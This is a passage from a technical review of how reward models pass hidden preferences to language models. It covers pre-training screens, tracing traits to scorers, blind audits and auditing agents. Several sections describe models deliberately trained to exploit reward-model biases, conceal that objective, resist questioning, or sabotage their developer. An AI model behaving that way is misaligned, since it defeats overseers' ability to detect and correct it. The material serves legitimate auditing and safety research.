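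None of the 30 surveyed works on such repairs reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. The evidence from He and colleagues has the same problem. They used their six biases to retrain the reward model, and its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The benchmark is a fixed test, so it doesn't show what a policy trained with the repaired model would do.

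Lamparth and colleagues recommend a check that takes fairly little compute. Developers can use the repaired reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and report whether the repair changed the scale of the scores, since a change in scale alone can change the policy.

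### A screen for named dispositions

Matched pairs can't detect a preference that leaves no visible trace in the text, because there is no feature to edit. For such cases, Kim and Choi propose a screen based on the emission and absorption measurements from their experiments with judges that love animals.

The tester chooses a disposition and its opposite, such as rude and polite, and writes two prompts, one to give the judge each disposition. The starting policy writes several responses to each training prompt, and both versions of the judge score them all. The tester first checks for emission, which means that the disposition affects the scores. The tester then measures absorption, the correlation that shows whether the responses the rude judge favours would also move the policy towards rudeness. A correlation near zero predicts no transfer, and a negative one predicts that training will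 at first push the policy towards politeness.

Kim and Choi compared these predictions with the training results for their twelve combinations of disposition, student and type of list. In the three combinations with correlations closest to zero, they detected no transfer at any point. The other nine all started to move in the predicted direction. If each had been equally likely to start in either direction, independently of the others, the chance of all nine matching the predictions would be about 1 in 500.

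The later results were harder to predict. Two of the nine had reversed by the end of training, despite clearly positive correlations of 0.23 and 0.32. Two others, including the one with the highest correlation, 0.41, never showed an established effect. The screen also can't predict individual runs, whose outcomes emerged between steps 24 and 48 of 80. And the gap between "no transfer" and "transfer" is small, since the largest of the three near-zero correlations was 0.08 and the smallest of the other nine was 0.11.

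A more basic limitation of the screen is that the tester tells the judge which disposition to adopt. A positive result therefore means that a rude judge could make this policy ruder, but it doesn't establish that the judge is rude when nobody tells it to be. This makes the screen more useful for comparing possible judges, or different wordings of a judge's prompt, than for discovering what a judge already prefers.

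### Cost, access and what nobody thought to name

The methods differ considerably in what they require:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Needs a named preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Scores | Rewriting a few hundred responses | Yes |
| Feature regression | Scores | Labelling thousands of responses | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder on the scorer | Scorer's parameters | Training the autoencoder and interpreting its features | No, but a person must recognize the feature |
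| Automated search | Scores and a trusted judge | Judging hundreds of candidates per topic | No, but a language model must propose it |
| Best-of-n or a short training run | Scores and the starting policy | Generating many responses, or training | Yes, for each feature tracked |
| Disposition screen | Judge's scores and the policy's parameters | Scoring under many prompts, plus gradients | Yes |

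Most of these methods can find only the preferences that someone thought to name. Replacing "goblin" with a more ordinary noun in a few hundred responses would have been an easy test of OpenAI's Nerdy reward, but nobody had a reason to try it before the goblins appeared. An automated search might have proposed the word if enough of the sampled answers contained it, but a judge that rated the goblins favorably would still not have flagged them.

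## Tracing a trait in a finished model back to its scorer

Tests before training will miss some preferences, so developers may have to work backwards from a trait they didn't expect. Suppose a new chatbot ends many of its replies with a proverb, though nobody asked for proverbs. It could have picked up the habit from pretraining text, from example answers, from an earlier model's reused answers or from a scorer. It could also have come to believe that its scorer likes proverbs. Each origin predicts something different:

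| Origin | When the trait first appears | Does the scorer favour it in matched responses? | Effect of retraining with a different scorer | Effect of changing the model's beliefs about its scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | In the pretrained model | Not necessarily | Trait remains | None |
| Example answers | During supervised fine-tuning | Not necessarily | Trait remains | None |
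| An earlier model's answers | In whichever stage reuses them | Not necessarily, though the earlier model's scorer may have | Trait remains | None |
| The scorer's preference | During reinforcement learning | Yes | Trait shrinks or disappears | None |
| A belief about the scorer | Once the model holds the belief and seeks approval | Not necessarily | Trait remains until the belief changes | Trait follows the belief |

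These predictions assume that a trait has a single origin, but it can have several. Pretraining might leave a model using proverbs in 1 percent of its replies, and a scorer might then raise that to 60 percent. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how much the scorer added than whether the trait began with it.

### Comparing checkpoints

The easiest test is to measure the trait in checkpoints saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) for the positions that small Llama and Qwen models take on contested topics. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

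Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect. Training a Llama model on a dataset of real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and essentially all of that rise came in the first 9 percent of training steps. Later preference training on a standard dataset changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which seems to understate it slightly, since PPO with a reward model still raised support by 11 points on immigration and 20 on climate change.

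They also built comparisons in which the two answers took opposite sides. DPO on these comparisons raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was preferred. PPO with a reward model trained on the same comparisons left support unchanged, probably because of the KL penalty, since support changed more when the penalty's coefficient, β, was smaller. A preference in the training data can thus fail to reach the policy, and comparing checkpoints would reveal that.

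*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares Google's production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Their results on safety tests were very similar, so later training seems to have added little to the properties those tests measure.

A trait that is present before reinforcement learning could still have come from a scorer, because an earlier model that a scorer shaped may have written the example answers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) points out that earlier models also write or rank the responses used in preference training. Deleting the examples that visibly show a trait may not remove it, so a trait that survives this filtering may still come from the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three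 traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning alone and that other models lack, including confusion about dates.

Rare traits are easy to miss at the early checkpoints. If a model uses a proverb in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 500 replies has a 61 percent chance of containing none. The habit would then seem to begin during reinforcement learning, even though that training only made it more common.

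Sometimes the explanation is a mistake in the training data. Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this with a tool that converts a model's internal activity into text. The text suggested that the model had wrongly taken the user for a native speaker of the other language. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

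### Comparing the scores of training responses

If the trait grew during reinforcement learning, developers can compare the scores of training responses with and without it, as OpenAI did for goblins, and check whether the difference is large enough to explain the growth. Suppose the share of replies with proverbs rose from 2 to 14 percent, which raises the log odds by 2.08. Under the ideal rule that links scores to frequencies, a uniform bonus d raises the log odds by d/β, so at β = 0.05 the scorer would need to score replies with proverbs about 0.10 points higher. If the measured difference is only 0.01, a direct bonus for proverbs explains little of the growth.

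This calculation needs the scores as the training algorithm used them, after any rescaling such as GRPO's. Scoring the same replies with the proverbs deleted would show whether the scorer favours the proverbs themselves, but showing that this preference caused the habit requires training the model again.

### Changing the scorer and training again

One option is to repeat the reinforcement learning run from its starting checkpoint with a different scorer, keeping the prompts, settings and number of steps the same. Kundu and colleagues used this design to compare policies trained with different preference models. If proverbs stay rare in the new run, the original scorer probably contributed to the habit.

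But two scorers usually differ in many ways. The new one might penalize proverbs, or its scores might vary less, so that the policy moves less in every respect. Comparing the two policies' KL divergences from the starting model helps detect the second problem. Conversely, if both scorers come from the same base model, they may share the preference, and the habit would return even though the original scorer had caused it.

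Removing only the suspect part of the reward avoids most of these problems. Developers could delete any proverbs from a reply before scoring it and train on that score, so that proverbs no longer affect the reward but the rest of the reply counts as before. Kim and Choi intervened in this way when they removed only the difference between their two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared. The method works best when the suspect part is easy to isolate, and a flattering tone is harder to delete cleanly than a proverb.

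If the total reward is a weighted sum of several scorers' outputs, developers can also set the suspect scorer's weight to zero. The example below uses invented numbers. The starting model uses proverbs in 2 percent of replies. The developers train it five times with the full reward and five times without the suspect scorer. The two runs in each row share a random seed, which determines the order of the prompts and the random choices in sampling.

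| Seed (invented data) | Proverbs with the full reward | Proverbs without the suspect scorer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% | 7 |
| 2 | 11% | 12% | −1 |
| 3 | 18% | 5% | 13 |
| 4 | 9% | 10% | −1 |
| 5 | 17% | 5% | 12 |
| Average | 14% | 8% | 6 |

The rise is 12 points with the suspect scorer and 6 points without it, so the suspect scorer accounts for 6 points. The other 6 are general drift, which could occur because another scorer rewards friendly endings or because training makes common phrases more common. Someone who compared only checkpoints would attribute all 12 points to reinforcement learning with this reward.

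With only one pair of runs, the developers might have concluded that the scorer caused most of the habit (seed 3) or that it slightly discouraged it (seed 2). Even five pairs are too few here. The differences have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.0 and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14 points. Twenty pairs with the same average and spread would narrow it to between 3 and 9.

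Real experiments can be just as noisy. In Kim and Choi's runs, the standard deviation of the movement that both students shared was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect under study.

### The blind audit of 2025

All these methods start from a known trait. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. Four teams investigated the model from the chocolate example. Anthropic had also trained this model to hide that it exploits reward models' supposed biases.

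*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that the searches could take tens of researcher-hours and still fail.

Some methods get around the model's training to conceal its objective by having it write as someone other than the assistant. An investigator can have the model write the user's next message, or continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person. In the original model, the first method revealed information about the reward-model biases in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. Both rates are high enough to be useful if an investigator can draw hundreds of samples. In the open replication based on Llama, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found that both methods almost always failed once the model had been trained to resist questioning.

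The original audit also examined the model's internals, using a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the synthetic documents about the biases. An investigator without access to the training data could not have built that autoencoder. The general-purpose autoencoder used on the replication had a feature connected with exploiting the biases, but nobody tested whether it would have led a team to the objective.

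The audit is encouraging evidence that teams can find a model's objective, but it is a weaker test of whether they can trace that objective to its source. A team could correctly report that the model tries to please reward models without establishing whether it learned this from the documents, the example answers or the scores. Anthropic knew the source because it had designed the training.

### Auditing agents

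AI agents can play such a game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human teams know the answer after playing once. Researchers can therefore use agents to measure how often a method works. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the same model with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be lower on other models.

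Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to these successes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later showed that agents can sometimes succeed without the training data if they can read translations of the model's internal activity. That would help an investigator who has a model's parameters but not its training data.

AuditBench tests agents on a wider range of models. It contains 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text.

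The success rate depended heavily on how the experimenters had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Models in the hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations rather than from documents describing it, and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A model would also learn a trait from a scorer without a written description, so the hardest group's rate may be the better guide for such traits.

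Agents that received summaries of conversations from another auditing tool scored 30.9 percent, slightly worse than agents with chat alone, partly because they spent their time on the tool's false leads. Agents stronger than Haiku 4.5 might cope better.

Some failures in such tests may also occur because the target model doesn't reliably show the expected behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models. Only seven met its requirements, which included showing the documented behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Its proposed method worked on all seven, but that success rate excludes the six models that failed the screen. The success rates given above come from the Llama versions.

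Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They first fine-tune many copies of one model to have known behaviours, then train a single small set of extra parameters that makes each copy report its own behaviour. The add-on can then be attached to a new model from the same base, and can make that model report behaviours that were not in the add-on's training data. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59 percent of AuditBench investigations, about the same as the best tool in AuditBench's own tests.

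With the add-on, the Llama replication of Anthropic's model admitted to 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. But the model never said that it was trying to earn high scores from reward models. This is a serious gap for tracing, because a list of 16 odd habits doesn't show what connects them.

Audits can do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, and Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. Most traits a model picks up from a scorer wouldn't be concealed on purpose either, but they would be much less noticeable than sabotage.

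### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can search for what changed. Kocher and colleagues feed the same ordinary text to both versions and calculate, for every possible next token,

change = logit after training − logit before training

where a logit is the raw number that a language model converts into a probability. At each position in the text they record the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. About 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each are enough. Many tokens with raised logits remain too improbable for the model to write, so the method can detect a change that doesn't show in its answers.

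The highest-ranked tokens in a comparison of the Llama replication with the original Llama included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several forms of "AI". Together, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The text used for the comparison matters, because a bias about colour words in Spanish responses showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

This comparison reflects every change between the two versions, so to examine a scorer, developers should compare the checkpoints immediately before and after reinforcement learning. If "proverb" appeared near the top of that list, they would know what to look for and could then compare scores and retrain as above.

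Developers can also compare the two versions' written answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that having a language model describe the differences works about as well as using sparse autoencoders, and usually gives more abstract descriptions. Such descriptions could help identify a trait like flattery, which no single word marks.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that success rates for these comparison methods can't be compared across some studies, because some count how many suspicious inputs a method catches while others grade an agent's description of the whole model. Most tests use models with deliberately implanted traits. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training on a narrow subject is easy to detect inside a model. A scorer's slight preference,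 learned along with thousands of other things, would probably leave a fainter trace.

### Costs, missing records and what to keep

Twenty pairs of runs means training the model 40 times, which a developer is unlikely to do with a very large model just to learn why it uses proverbs. In a cheaper version, each run starts from a checkpoint saved shortly before the habit began to spread and lasts only long enough for the two groups to diverge. Developers can also experiment on a smaller model, though it may not respond to the scorer in the same way.

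Tracing a trait takes more training runs when several scorers act at once. Suppose two scorers each add a bonus of 0.1 for proverbs to the total reward, β is 0.02, and the starting model uses proverbs in 1 percent of replies. The ideal policy uses them in 99.6 percent of replies with both scorers and in 60 percent with either one alone. Removing one scorer lowers the frequency by about 40 points and removing the other lowers it by another 59, so the scorer removed second seems more responsible. In log odds, each scorer adds 5 regardless of the order. To measure these effects, developers need runs with both scorers, with each one alone, and with neither, and every further scorer doubles the number of conditions.

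Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Shenoy and colleagues note that opaque training data and reward models complicate audits. Someone with access only to a chatbot can measure how often it uses proverbs and compare successive releases, but the developer may have changed the data, the scorers and the system prompt in the same release. Open models with published checkpoints and scorers are easier to investigate.

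Even a developer needs saved copies of its models to trace a trait back to a scorer. To find out when the trait appeared, it needs checkpoints from before, during and after each stage of training. To test the scorer's preferences later, it needs the scorer itself and any prompt a judge used. If the scorer was a discriminator or value network that learned alongside the policy, the developer needs copies from several points in the run, because the final version may no longer have the preference that caused the trait.

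The developer also needs a large sample of the responses written during training, with the prompt and each scorer's separate score. The total reward alone won't show which scorer favoured the proverbs. The log should also include the scorers' weights, the value of β and any rescaling of the scores, because changing any of them can turn a scorer's harmless preference into a habit in the model. To repeat the run, the developer also needs the code, the order of the data and the random seeds.

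When a developer reuses a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, they should record which model wrote each answer, under what system prompt, and which scorer selected it. Without this record, a habit that came from an old scorer looks like one that came from ordinary example answers.

A model's responses and their scores take up little storage. Ten million 500-token responses take roughly 20 gigabytes as plain text, while a single checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer without the storage for many checkpoints can still keep the responses and scores.
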